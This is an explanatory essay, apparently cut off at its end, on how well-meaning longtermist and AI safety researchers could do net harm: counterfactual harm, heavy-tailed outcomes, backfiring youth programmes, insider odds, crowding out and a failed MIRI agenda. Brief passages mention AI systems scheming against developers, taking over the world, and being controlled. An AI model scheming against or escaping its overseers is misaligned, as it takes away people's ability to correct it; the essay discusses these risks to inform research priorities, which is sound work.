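# How a longtermist researcher could do net harm despite good intentions, and the most likely routes

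## What does it mean for a research career to do net harm?

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters usually reason that people living thousands of years from now matter as much as people living today, that there could be vastly more of them, and that some present choices will predictably affect how their lives go. A stronger version makes the long-run future *the* key priority. The word dates from 2017. Before then, people mostly said they were interested in reducing existential risk, which is still what most longtermist researchers work on.

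An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) listed three possibilities besides extinction: humanity never reaches advanced technology, reaches it in a dismal and irreparable form, or reaches it in good shape but later ruins its prospects. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives examples short of extinction, such as a nuclear war that leaves the survivors permanently at subsistence, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%, though he cautioned that these figures rely heavily on subjective judgement.

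According to Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 partly to study existential risks. The work has since spread well beyond that institute. A longtermist researcher today might argue in a paper that engineered pandemics deserve more money than asteroids, invent a way to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, warn a ministry about a new technology, advise a company, train students or set up an organisation. Michael Dickens, who surveyed AI safety work for the research group Rethink Priorities and identified 77 organisations, notes that technical and policy research reduces risk only when governments and AI companies adopt its recommendations. Most of the good a researcher does therefore depends on how other people act on the work, and so would much of any harm.

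### Worse than what?

Net harm means leaving the world worse, all effects counted, than it would have been had the person not done the work. The comparison is with the counterfactual: what would have happened had the person not acted, including what others would have done instead. As a sum,

net effect = (value of the world with the work) − (value of the world without it),

and the work does net harm when the result is negative. The state of the world before the researcher started doesn't appear in the formula. A field can improve every year while one of its members holds it back.

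*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good, provides the standard illustration. A first-year medical student finds a seriously injured pedestrian on a busy street, announces that they know first aid, and begins treatment. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The first aid may well be better than nothing, but the student has still made things worse, because without them the pedestrian would have had an ambulance and an experienced doctor.

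The example is useful because the harm is hard to see at the scene. Onlookers see the student helping but don't notice that no ambulance came. The student could go home proud, and the passer-by might agree. 80,000 Hours adds that the ambulance stays free to attend to someone else, possibly someone in a worse state. Counting all effects includes that benefit, which in a city with enough emergencies could change whether the student did net harm.

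Similar reasoning applies to donations. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of GDP, so the £1,000 would most likely have gone to another charity eventually. The fundraiser does good only if their charity uses the money better than the other one would have, and each successful appeal does a little harm if it uses the money worse.

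Philosophers call a stricter version of this test the counterfactual comparative account of harm. On this account, an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't happen, meaning the one most like the actual world (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). Philosophers developed the account for harm to individuals, but its difficulties also apply to careers.

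One of them concerns harms that would have happened anyway. Hanna discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. On the counterfactual account, the heart attack did him no overall harm (leaving aside which death hurts more). Many philosophers find that absurd, but Hanna accepts it, and explains the discomfort by saying that the heart attack still harms Batman *pro tanto* (in one respect), because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived him of his future.

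Research can produce cases like that of the heart attack and the cannonball. Two laboratories might both work out how to make a virus more dangerous, with the slower one due to publish a month after the faster one. The faster laboratory's net harm is whatever difference that month makes, and the slower one's is close to nil. Yet if neither had done the work, the world would have lacked the method. So the net harms of individual researchers can add up to far less than the harm their field does as a group, and each researcher can truthfully say in their defence that someone else would have done the work.

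*The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* argues that in most ordinary cases, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he wouldn't have been. This is a serious problem for assessing research. If one applicant wins a grant, there may be no fact about what the losing applicant would have discovered with the money. Hanna leaves room for a weaker reading, based on what people would *probably* have done, and any practical assessment of a career has to settle for that.

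### Wasted effort, missed chances and bad luck

Many disappointing careers do no net harm. Some have no effect, because nobody reads the work or because someone equally able would have done it. Probably Good's *Counterfactual Impact* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who saves many lives directly but makes a smaller difference than that suggests, since other doctors would absorb some of the workload. Similarly, a researcher's effect shrinks towards zero if an equally good candidate would have taken their place, but replaceability alone doesn't make it negative.

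Other careers do good, but less than they could have. Suppose a researcher's project makes the world 10 units better, and another project open to her would have made it 40 units better. The world is still 10 units better off, but she has missed out on 30 more. Economists call the forgone benefit an opportunity cost.

The line between a missed chance and a harm is less clear than it looks from these numbers. If she had firmly decided on the better project and then dropped it, she would have done that project had she not done her actual work, so on a strict reading she has done 30 units of harm. Hanna discusses the same puzzle using an example in which Batman means to give Robin a set of golf clubs but then keeps them, and concludes that changing his mind can harm Robin if Batman really would have handed them over. For careers, it makes more sense to use a fixed baseline in which the researcher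 has an ordinary job with no particular bearing on the far future, and everyone else (funders, employers, rivals, readers) does whatever they would probably have done without her. Projects she could have done but didn't then count as missed chances, while winning a grant that would have gone to a better team counts against her.

Judging an act ex ante means judging it by what the person could have known beforehand, while judging it ex post means judging it by how things turned out, which depends partly on luck. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* gives the example of a doctor choosing between a procedure that certainly causes 10 minutes of pain and one with a 90% chance of no pain and a 10% chance of 20 minutes of pain. The second procedure's expected pain is 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, so the doctor should choose it. One patient in ten will suffer 10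 minutes more than they would have with the first procedure, and for that patient the right choice ex ante was harmful ex post.

Philosophers have long disagreed about how far bad luck should count against someone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly but say she isn't to blame. Others judge an act by the consequences the person foresaw, or by those the person could have foreseen, and the difference matters a good deal for researchers. In the same entry, Bob feeds his children a hamburger without noticing that it is rotten, and they fall ill. He didn't foresee this, but he easily could have. A newcomer to biosecurity who publicises a weakness that any experienced colleague would have kept quiet about is much more like Bob than like Alice.

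A purely ex post standard doesn't work for effects on the far future. Greaves imagines helping somebody to cross the road. The small delay changes which people later come into existence, and a century later this leads, unforeseeably, to a permanent totalitarian regime. Almost any act could have such a result, and so could refraining from it. The possibility is therefore no reason to refuse to help someone across the road, or to avoid a research career. 80,000 Hours likewise sets aside cases where someone made the best available decision but bad luck led to a bad outcome.

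So the useful question is mostly ex ante, and it still has two parts that people tend to run together: how likely a career is to do harm, and whether its expected effect is negative. Imagine a career with a 95% chance of making the world 1 unit better and a 5% chance of making it 40 units worse. It will probably do good. Its expected effect is 0.95 − 2 = −1.05, which is a bad bet. A career with a 45% chance of a small harm and a 55% chance of a large benefit is a good one, even though it ends badly almost half the time. (All of this assumes that someone can put rough numbers on the far future at all, which some philosophers doubt.)

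### Why attractive causes carry more danger

People who want their careers to matter often look for important, neglected problems and try to gain influence over them. 80,000 Hours recommends this, but concedes that each part of the advice also increases the harm a person could do. Setting back work on an important problem does more harm than setting back work on a trivial one. In a neglected area, one person can change the direction of the whole effort, for better or worse. And the more influence someone has, the more their mistakes matter. An aspiring novelist whom nobody will publish has wasted some time at worst, while a researcher in a small, important field can do much more damage than that.

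Bostrom's arithmetic gives an idea of how large the harm could be. He takes a conservative figure of 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, which assumes that a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. Longtermists often cite calculations of this kind as a reason to enter the field, but the same arithmetic applies to increases in risk. Someone who raises the risk by the same amount, which is far too small for anyone to detect, causes an expected loss of a hundred million lives. Bostrom also argues that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", would almost certainly outweigh the direct benefit.

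*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* cites a careers podcast guest who said that anyone who wants a small but robustly positive impact should perhaps work on global poverty or farm animal welfare. The larger impact that draws people to AI, the guest said, comes with "huge uncertainty about the sign", that is, about whether the effect is good or bad.

This argument shows that harm in these fields could be enormous, but it provides no evidence of how often harm happens.

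### Fragile fields

For the likelihood, the character of the field matters more than the stakes. 80,000 Hours uses the term "fragile fields" for areas where well-meant work is especially apt to set everyone back, and expects the trouble to gather under these conditions:

- The field has no settled reputation or direction, so early work shapes how outsiders see it and where it goes next.
- Feedback is weak. Someone who has lowered the risk of extinction and someone who has slightly raised it will both, in all likelihood, look out of the window and see a world that hasn't ended.
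- Experts don't agree on the nature of the problem and nobody can easily measure it, so people judge it by whoever happens to be working on it.
- Another group opposes the field and can use one member's mistake to discredit the rest.
- Uncovering or spreading sensitive information can itself cause harm.
- Things are already going unexpectedly well, in which case a random disturbance is more likely to make them worse than better.

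Global health meets few of these conditions. It is an enormous area with an established reputation, most people accept it as legitimate, and its workers can often measure success. 80,000 Hours considers it relatively safe, though people can still fail there and cause harm. Reducing extinction risk is generally riskier. 80,000 Hours says that policy and strategy for transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society) "might be the very riskiest that we recommend". People dispute whether the problem is legitimate, the field has no established reputation yet, success is hard to measure, and a central aim is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict.

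That ranking is hedged, but it is worth taking seriously because it goes against the interests of the organisation that made it, which steers people towards this work. It compares fields, though, so it is weak evidence about any one career within them. 80,000 Hours also worries that talk of accidental harm will frighten careful people away from valuable projects while reckless people carry on.

### The routes to harm

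A longtermist researcher could do net harm by:

- misleading a field, or crowding out better work;
- discovering or publicising true information that helps someone cause a catastrophe;
- making AI systems more powerful, or bringing powerful systems sooner, in the course of trying to make them safe;
- making a technology safer, or making it look safer, so that people take greater risks with it;
- giving policy advice, issuing warnings or seeking influence in ways that backfire;
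- lying, cheating or otherwise behaving badly in the belief that the stakes excuse it;
- being wrong about what is good for the future, and succeeding.

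## How often does well-meant work backfire?

Nobody tracks how many existential risk careers have done net harm, so any estimate has to rely on general arguments about how the effects of well-meant projects vary, trials of social programmes that went wrong, and the guesses of people in the field.

### The other heavy tail

Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of improving the world. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that much of the movement's appeal depends on what they call the Heavy Tail Hypothesis, the empirical claim that the best causes and charities do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. A distribution has a heavy tail when a few extreme cases account for much of the total. If the hypothesis is true, it makes sense to spend a lot of effort finding the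 best ones, and to back long shots.

Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the usual reasons for expecting a few hugely good projects are also reasons for expecting a few hugely harmful ones, which would form a heavy left tail. History includes spectacular disasters as well as the spectacular successes that effective altruists cite. Effective altruists also say that charity isn't an efficient market, so excellent opportunities can go unused for years. By the same reasoning, terrible projects can continue for years.

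The paper also argues that, before anyone has studied a project, uncertainty about its effect should span many orders of magnitude. The effect of an intervention such as handing out malaria nets is the product of many separate quantities, and products of many independent quantities tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. The paper adds that a project can displace a better one, in which case the loss could be as large as the hoped-for gain.

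A class of projects can therefore do net harm even if almost every member does good. If ninety-nine of a hundred research projects each make the world 1 unit better and the last makes it 200 units worse, the total is 99 − 200 = −101. An evaluator who picked ten of them at random would have a 90% chance of seeing only successes. Kokotajlo and Oprea use this point against the philosopher William MacAskill, who had suggested that the value of the best member of a class roughly indicates the value of the class. They also note that preventing a disastrous project is itself a hugely good project. In the example, stopping the hundredth project would do about twice as much good as the other ninety-nine combined.

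The arithmetic behind the multiplication argument is sound, and it explains why effects vary so much in size. It doesn't show that any of them are harmful, because multiplying positive numbers never gives a negative one. There can be a left tail of harmful effects only if at least one of the factors can be negative.

Research probably meets that condition. Very roughly, the effect of advice to governments is the number of officials who follow it, times the importance of the decisions they use it for, times how much better or worse it makes each decision. The last factor can be negative, and then the other two multiply the harm just as they would multiply a benefit. A bad paper that nobody reads does almost no harm, so large harms are most plausible from work that many people rely on.

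Both tails can also be heavy without containing equally many projects. People choose work that they expect to help, and colleagues talk them out of some of their worse ideas. If this does any good, the left tail should contain fewer projects than the right. Kokotajlo and Oprea don't attempt a full assessment of the evidence, and put the burden of proof on those who deny that the tails are heavy. That seems fair as a reply to anyone who treats zero as the worst result of trying to help, but this argument provides no estimate of how often projects land in the left tail.

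### Two social programmes that did harm

Criminology offers something more solid, because criminologists have tested well-meant programmes against comparison groups.

Scared Straight and similar programmes take teenagers into prisons to meet inmates, hoping to frighten them out of crime. *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine experiments from eight US states, with 946 participants aged 14 to 20. A different research team ran each experiment, so one group's methods can't explain the results. The review found no evidence that the programmes worked. In a combined analysis of the seven studies that reported reoffending rates, the programmes significantly raised the odds of offending.

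In a later version, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022) checked whether weak studies were responsible. They used odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means participants did worse than similar young people who did not take part.

| Studies removed | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
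| One with inadequate randomisation | 1.47 | 1.03 to 2.11 |
| One that lost many participants | 1.96 | 1.25 to 3.08 |
| Both | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.58 |

If 40 in 100 similar teenagers would offend anyway, an odds ratio of 1.68 raises that to about 53 in 100. The intervals are wide, and the lowest estimate is barely distinguishable from no effect, but every estimate shows an increase in offending.

Frightening teenagers is fairly harsh, and some people might have guessed that it would go badly. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is more disturbing because its treatment was so kind. Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, planned it in the 1930s to keep boys in two working-class areas of Massachusetts out of trouble. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years After the Intervention* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists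 sorted 650 boys aged 5 to 13 into matched pairs, using 142 variables such as health, aggressiveness and home life. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. Wartime shortages cut the study to 506 boys in 1942, and when one boy left, his match left too.

On average, counsellors visited each treated boy twice a month for five and a half years. They took the boys on trips, tutored them, played games with them and advised their families. McCord (1978) reports that over 100 of the boys received medical or psychiatric attention and a quarter went to summer camps. The control boys received no special services.

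Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no effect on crime. Then the criminologist Joan McCord traced the men in the late 1970s, when they were about 47. By Welsh and colleagues' account, the treated men were significantly more likely than the controls to have:

- committed two or more crimes;
- shown symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness;
- worked in less prestigious occupations;
- had high blood pressure or heart trouble;
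- died before the age of 35.

Yet about two thirds of the treated men felt the project had helped them, and most remembered their counsellors fondly, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995). The article also includes the caveat that the individual differences between the groups were very small.

A later follow-up weakens this finding somewhat. By the end of 2017, at least 446 of the 506 men had died, and Welsh and colleagues compared the 235 pairs in which they could trace both members. In those pairs, 220 of the treated men and 210 of the controls had died, a relative risk of 1.05 with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.11. Deaths before 40 didn't differ significantly either. Although their estimates still lean slightly towards harm, they concluded that the harm to mortality hadn't persisted. They couldn't test whether the same was true of crime.

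The coin toss also may not have produced comparable groups. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane, Yohros and colleagues, 2023) cites a reanalysis in which the control boys had started out slightly better off on 19 of 20 variables. The differences were small, but because nearly all of them favoured the control boys, it is harder to attribute all the later harm to the counsellors. One explanation for the harm is that the boys who went to summer camp encouraged each other's bad behaviour, but these boys had chosen to go, so they may already have differed from their matches.

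Criminologists discuss these two programmes because they went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often well-meant work backfires. The harms were also modest compared with those in Kokotajlo and Oprea's tail, where one project outweighs a hundred good ones. In these programmes, many participants became somewhat more likely to get into trouble.

Existential risk work lacks most of what made the trials possible. Counsellors gave hundreds of boys roughly the same treatment, and researchers could later count convictions and deaths. There is only one world, so nobody can compare how often humanity goes extinct with and without a given paper on AI policy. Projects also differ from one another, so even a perfect measurement of one would be only a rough guide to the next.

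The difficulty of telling whether the work helped does carry over. Most of the treated men thought the programme had done them good, and without the control group, researchers would probably have concluded that it had. Even with the control group, the apparent effect depended on when researchers measured it: they found none at first, then harm, then no clear difference in deaths. Someone who works on a risk to the far future has less evidence to go on than Cabot's counsellors did.

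### What insiders guess

In an interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who had since joined the AI company Anthropic, whether anyone could be reasonably confident that a well-chosen AI project does good. Wiblin recalled that ten years earlier, people had talked about odds of 51/49. He now thought the odds were closer to 60/40 for work such as improving security or studying the inner workings of AI systems, judged by whether people will look back in 20 to 50 years and think it was for the best.

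He added that by far the most likely outcome is that the work doesn't matter. His 60/40 split therefore applies only to projects that do. If 3% of projects matter, a project has a 1.8% chance of helping and a 1.2% chance of doing harm, rather than 40%.

Karnofsky was more pessimistic about work meant to affect how the whole future goes. He thought the odds were "worse than 51/49", though still slightly better than even, and agreed that 60/40 becomes more reasonable as the scope of the hoped-for impact shrinks. For example, research on detecting whether an AI system is scheming against its developers could draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or convince them that the problem is closer to solved than it is. It could also help a malicious group keep control of its own AI systems. He said that even an excellent researcher could do net harm by annoying the wrong person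 at the wrong time.

Some of this is specific to AI. People in global health mostly agree that fewer children should die of preventable diseases, whereas almost any aim in AI has a coalition pursuing the opposite. Karnofsky worries about AI systems taking over the world and also about the wrong humans doing so, and measures against one can make the other more likely. But he gives more weight to a reason that has little to do with AI. Bed nets would also come out very close to 50/50 if they were judged by their effects on all future generations.

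Wiblin then suggested that if twice as many people worked on every kind of AI safety, the chance of improvement would be better than 51%. Karnofsky agreed, because noise tends to cancel out in a larger sample. Suppose 10,000 independent projects each have a 51% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. Their total effect would be positive about 98% of the time.

That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but researchers read the same papers and talk to the same people, so if they share a mistaken strategy, their errors add up instead of cancelling. It also assumes that every harm is the same size as every benefit, whereas a heavy left tail means that a few harms are much larger. One project that did 1,000 units of harm would outweigh the expected total of all the others, which is about 200 units.

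In June 2026, Schmied, who compiled a list of ways that AI safety work could do harm, roughly estimated that there was maybe a 60% chance that the field had been net positive so far. Schmied held this estimate very loosely and didn't claim to have a properly considered view. It is the only one of the three estimates that concerns the past, and it covers everybody's work. By Karnofsky's reasoning, the whole field should have better odds than its individual members, so 60% for the field is more pessimistic than Wiblin's 60/40 for a well-chosen project.

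People who think that AI safety does more harm than good have an obvious reason to leave it or never join, so guesses from those who remain probably lean optimistic. Even so, none of the three comes anywhere near certainty. (There are further reasons for doubting whether anyone can make such estimates at all.)

### Two lists of what could go wrong

In 2021, somebody asked the AI researcher Paul Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. Christiano works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He gave these possibilities, roughly from most to least plausible:

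1. He crowds out people who would have done better work on alignment, or makes the area look confused and sloppy, or gets the credit for ideas that others would have developed further.
2. He argues persuasively for conclusions that turn out to be wrong.
3. He helps irresponsible projects pass themselves off as contributions to alignment, which makes it harder for the world to block them.
4. He convinces people to worry less about alignment, so that they invest less in it.
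5. What he calls alignment brings dangerous AI sooner, because developers need his techniques to build powerful systems or to profit from them.

He thought the second was very likely to happen in some important cases. If he is 80% confident of something and wins people over, there is a 20% chance that he has pushed them in the wrong direction, and over many such issues he is bound to do so on some. That doesn't make the persuasion a mistake, since it pushes people in the right direction four times out of five.

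Schmied's list covers AI safety as a whole, and includes only dangers that Schmied takes seriously:

- Work on AI governance could produce bad regulation, raise the risk of war between great powers, or concentrate power too much or too little. Technical research can affect all of these indirectly.
- Activism could polarise people against the cause.
- Efforts to control AI systems could create an adversarial relationship with them.
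- Future AI systems might themselves be beings whose welfare matters. Preventing human extinction would then be worth less, and attempts to control AI could carry an s-risk, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.
- Misleading or not very useful work could create a false sense of security.
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, its members could become less honest and think less carefully.
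- Safety work could have a capabilities spillover, meaning that it makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful ones sooner.

Both lists include false security and capabilities spillover. The biggest difference is that Christiano puts crowding out first and Schmied doesn't mention it, perhaps because they were answering different questions. A researcher can easily take the place of a better one, but this mostly happens between members of the same field, so it is easy to miss when assessing the field as a whole. Schmied's first item is about governance, while Christiano said his own research isn't aimed at fighting anyone or gaining power.

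Schmied's list omits the worry that caution slows down only the most careful developers, which Schmied considers partly refuted because Anthropic has taken the lead and fears of China overtaking the United States have eased. It also omits the idea that AI systems will learn to misbehave from stories about AI catastrophes in their training data. Schmied replies that the data contain a great deal else, and that later stages of training move systems away from simply reproducing that data.

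The list also omits the risk of losing credibility by predicting a doom that doesn't come, because few safety researchers now make such predictions loudly and confidently enough for that to happen. More surprisingly, it omits the view that the future may contain so much suffering that saving it does harm. Schmied thinks this view matters in general but is a weak objection to AI safety, because an AI that replaced humanity would probably spread through the universe too. Finally, the list omits more exotic effects, such as those that would matter if the world were a simulation. Schmied admits to being confused about these and assumes for now that whatever is good here also has good effects there.

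A few of these dismissals depend on the state of the AI race in mid-2026 and could go out of date quickly. Schmied notes that people had known about every item on the main list, at least in principle, for several years, but doubts that anyone has thought of everything that belongs on it.

### When the likeliest result is nothing

Christiano considers the risks on his own list a minor worry. He thinks someone making a serious effort to do good should be far more concerned that their work might not matter than that it might do harm. He said that when effective altruists worry about large downsides, the numbers usually don't justify the worry.

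Suppose a research career has a 97% chance of no effect, a 2% chance of helping and a 1% chance of doing harm. If the help is worth *B* and the harm costs *H*, the expected value is

0.97 × 0 + 0.02*B* − 0.01*H*.

The career's expected value turns negative once *H* is more than twice *B*. If *B* = 100, the career is worth +1 when *H* = 100 and −1 when *H* = 300, even though the researcher is twice as likely to help as to harm in both cases.

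The 97% chance of having no effect doesn't change whether the expected value is positive or negative, because it shrinks the expected good and the expected harm in the same proportion. The sign depends on the ratio of the chance of helping to the chance of harming, and on how large the typical harm is compared with the typical benefit. With Wiblin's 60/40 split between helping and harming, the expected value turns negative once the typical harm is more than 1.5 times the typical benefit. With a 51/49 split, the harm only has to be just over 4% larger than the benefit.

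So the claim that most work has no effect isn't enough to dismiss the worry. Christiano's better argument is that changing the world a lot usually takes a lot of effort, so he doubts that people make enormous changes by accident. Researchers put their effort into the benefit, while the harm is mostly a side effect, so *H* should usually be smaller than *B*.

Christiano also grants that, because of butterfly effects, perhaps half of all well-intentioned actions end up making the world worse. This resembles Karnofsky's near-even odds, but the two can agree on it and still disagree about careers, because every choice has chance consequences of this kind, even helping somebody across the road. Christiano's claim is about predictable harms, which he thinks are seldom large enough to make a project harmful overall unless it was close to pointless anyway.

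Christiano made exceptions for biosecurity, where it does seem easier to make things worse than better, and for attempts to gain power or undermine other people's plans. The person he was talking to suggested another exception. Someone who set out to build intelligent machines because they thought intelligence is good would have been trying to help the world, but their work would have had a serious chance of being very bad for it. The other speaker agreed with Christiano that having no effect is the more important possibility, but argued that people working so close to such an example should keep looking for others like it.

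## Can a researcher mislead a field or crowd out better work?

Christiano ranked crowding out as the most likely way for his own research to do harm. It happens when a researcher uses up something that a better project would have used, even if nobody does bad work.

A research project can crowd out better work by taking people and money, since a scientist who joins one team isn't working on another and a funder can spend a grant only once. It also competes for limited attention. Scientists get most of the credit for being first, so a half-finished paper on a question makes it less rewarding for someone abler to finish the job. Even announcing a project can put others off. 80,000 Hours believes that by saying it would research careers, it delayed anyone else in effective altruism from starting a similar project. It has also heard from several people who decided not to start a local effective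 altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group then became inactive.

Weak work can also discourage people from joining a young field. Any paper might be the first one a promising student reads, and a mediocre one may lead that student to choose another subject. 80,000 Hours suggests that researchers in such fields might do better to focus on their best ideas, though it also warns against perfectionism.

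A project that diverts money and people does the most damage when its founder is an unusually good salesperson or exaggerates its results, when donors and job applicants can't tell which projects are best, and when the money and people would otherwise have been put to good use. The exaggeration needn't be deliberate. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* describes how Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving, asked some of the people whose career changes the charity had counted among its biggest successes, in more detail, what they would have done otherwise. Some gave the charity a much smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the charity's effect on the career changes it tracked by a factor of two.

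### How likely does displacement have to be?

Kokotajlo and Oprea warned that displacing a better project can do as much harm as the new project was meant to do good. How much this matters depends on how likely displacement is.

Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of solving an important problem. With probability *q*, her project deters someone who would have had a 50% chance of an equally valuable success. Measured in expected successes, her net effect is

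0.30 − 0.50*q*.

If *q* is 0.2, she adds 0.20 of a success. If *q* is 0.6, her effect is zero, and above that she does net harm, even though her project is reasonable and may well succeed.

This formula assumes that two successes are worth twice as much as one, which might be true if the two people were working on different parts of a problem. If they are looking for the same answer and a second solution adds nothing, her work adds less. Without her, the chance of a solution is 50%. If both of them work on it independently, the chance rises to 65%, and if she deters the other person, it falls to 30%. Her net effect is then 0.15 − 0.35*q*, which is negative when *q* is above about 0.43.

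Neither threshold is easy to reach. A better candidate has to exist, be ready to start, and drop out after hearing of her plans. If there is a 50% chance that such a person exists and an 80% chance that she would deter them, *q* is 0.4, and her effect is still slightly positive on both versions. In a small field, many worthwhile projects have nobody working on them, so a newcomer who takes one up usually adds to the field's work without displacing anyone.

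Waiting for someone better also has a downside. If two people who each have a 30% chance of solving a problem both stand aside for a better candidate who doesn't exist, nobody solves it. 80,000 Hours considers it bad when qualified people spot a gap but leave it because they assume others are already working on it. It recommends asking around first, and perhaps merging with anyone who has similar plans.

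The case for going ahead is weaker where places are limited. A funder may support only one project on a topic, and a ministry may want only one adviser. Whoever wins such a place almost certainly displaces somebody, so the outcome depends on whether the selectors chose well. Colleagues also have to spend time training newcomers and coordinating with them. Still, I expect most newcomers' *q* to be well below 0.4, and crowding out to be more of a worry for people who are already prominent.

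### Persuasive error

A respected researcher can also set a field back by convincing others in it of something false. If everybody believes the same expert, they all end up on the same side of each question, including the questions the expert gets wrong. This is a risk even at Christiano's seemingly favorable odds of four good pushes for every bad one.

Suppose a hundred researchers each choose between two approaches to a problem, only one of which works, and twenty people on that approach are enough to solve the problem. If they choose independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, about sixty will pick the approach that works, and the field is almost certain to have the twenty it needs. If they all follow an expert who is right 80% of the time, the average rises to eighty, but there is a one in five chance that nobody picks the approach that works.

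Real researchers wouldn't be fully independent even without the expert, so the expert does less harm than this example suggests. The expert helps a great deal if the problem needs ninety people on the right approach. Deference does the most harm when a field needs a few people on each of several approaches and nobody knows which will work.

It also makes mistakes harder to notice. Ten people who reached a conclusion separately provide much better evidence than ten who read the same essay, but a newcomer hears ten people agreeing in both cases. 80,000 Hours advises people to separate their "impressions" (how things seem to them) from the view they hold after considering other people's opinions. They should usually act on the latter view when the stakes are high, but if they report only that view, listeners will count the same expert's opinion many times.

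### Earning to give

Early mistakes are especially hard to undo. When 80,000 Hours was new, it promoted earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, to donate much of the salary. The charity thought this was a good option but wasn't confident that it was the best one, and it accepted the easy publicity that the idea brought.

By August 2014, many people at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, supposedly the people who knew 80,000 Hours best, saw the charity mainly as an advocate of earning to give. 80,000 Hours had always thought that only a minority should take this path, and believes its association with earning to give put off people who would otherwise have been interested in its advice.

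80,000 Hours gives several reasons why such choices are hard to reverse. Most people give an organisation very little attention and never revise their first impression. Journalists draw on older articles. A stated view attracts people who agree with it, and managers find it hard to drop a strategy or dismiss the staff they hired to carry it out.

The charity tried to correct the mistake with a post saying that most people shouldn't earn to give, but this caused another mistake because the message spread in a much stronger form than the charity had intended. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes readers who concluded that earning to give was a bad option for almost everyone, or that the movement had no use for more money.

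That experience made the charity cautious when a similar problem arose with AI. In early 2020, a staff member informally asked several highly engaged members of the movement about 80,000 Hours' views. They thought it valued AI careers, relative to other longtermist work, two to five times more highly than its staff did. A blunt correction might have driven people out of what 80,000 Hours considered the most important field, so it publicised a wider range of careers instead.

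The poll was small and informal, but it shows that people can defer to a view nobody at the source holds. All of this is some evidence that early messages last, but it doesn't show that promoting earning to give did net harm. Some people presumably gave away money they would otherwise have kept, and nobody has counted those who lost interest.

### A research agenda that failed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that has studied the dangers of smarter-than-human AI for over two decades. It has announced that its main idea hasn't worked, which researchers seldom do.

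In 2017, MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align. It hoped to avoid relying on gradient descent, the repeated small corrections developers use to train modern AI systems. At the end of 2019, it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, said in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether the execution was poor, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

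MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but that included other research and moving staff during the pandemic. Some people on the project left, some tried to rescue it, and others turned to new experiments.

Whether the project did net harm depends on what its staff and donors would have done instead. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most other approaches to alignment. If they were right, the field lost little, but if they were wrong, several capable people spent about three years away from work that might have mattered. MIRI kept most of this research private, which limited how far any error could spread but also prevented outsiders from pointing out flaws in the theory. MIRI deserves credit for abandoning an unpromising project after three years, since many researchers would have carried on.

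MIRI (2024) has since concluded more broadly that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It now focuses on persuading policymakers and the public that governments should suspend frontier AI development. Technical researchers who change course because of this will do more good elsewhere if MIRI is right, but if it is wrong, it could draw people away from research that would have succeeded. The failure of MIRI's own project is only weak evidence about other projects, particularly since MIRI's set out to avoid the methods most AI systems depend on.

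### Is the whole field worth less than it claims?

A researcher can also misdirect resources by joining a field that gets more than it deserves. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists have overstated the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude. If he is right, anyone who repeats their figures to donors spreads the error.

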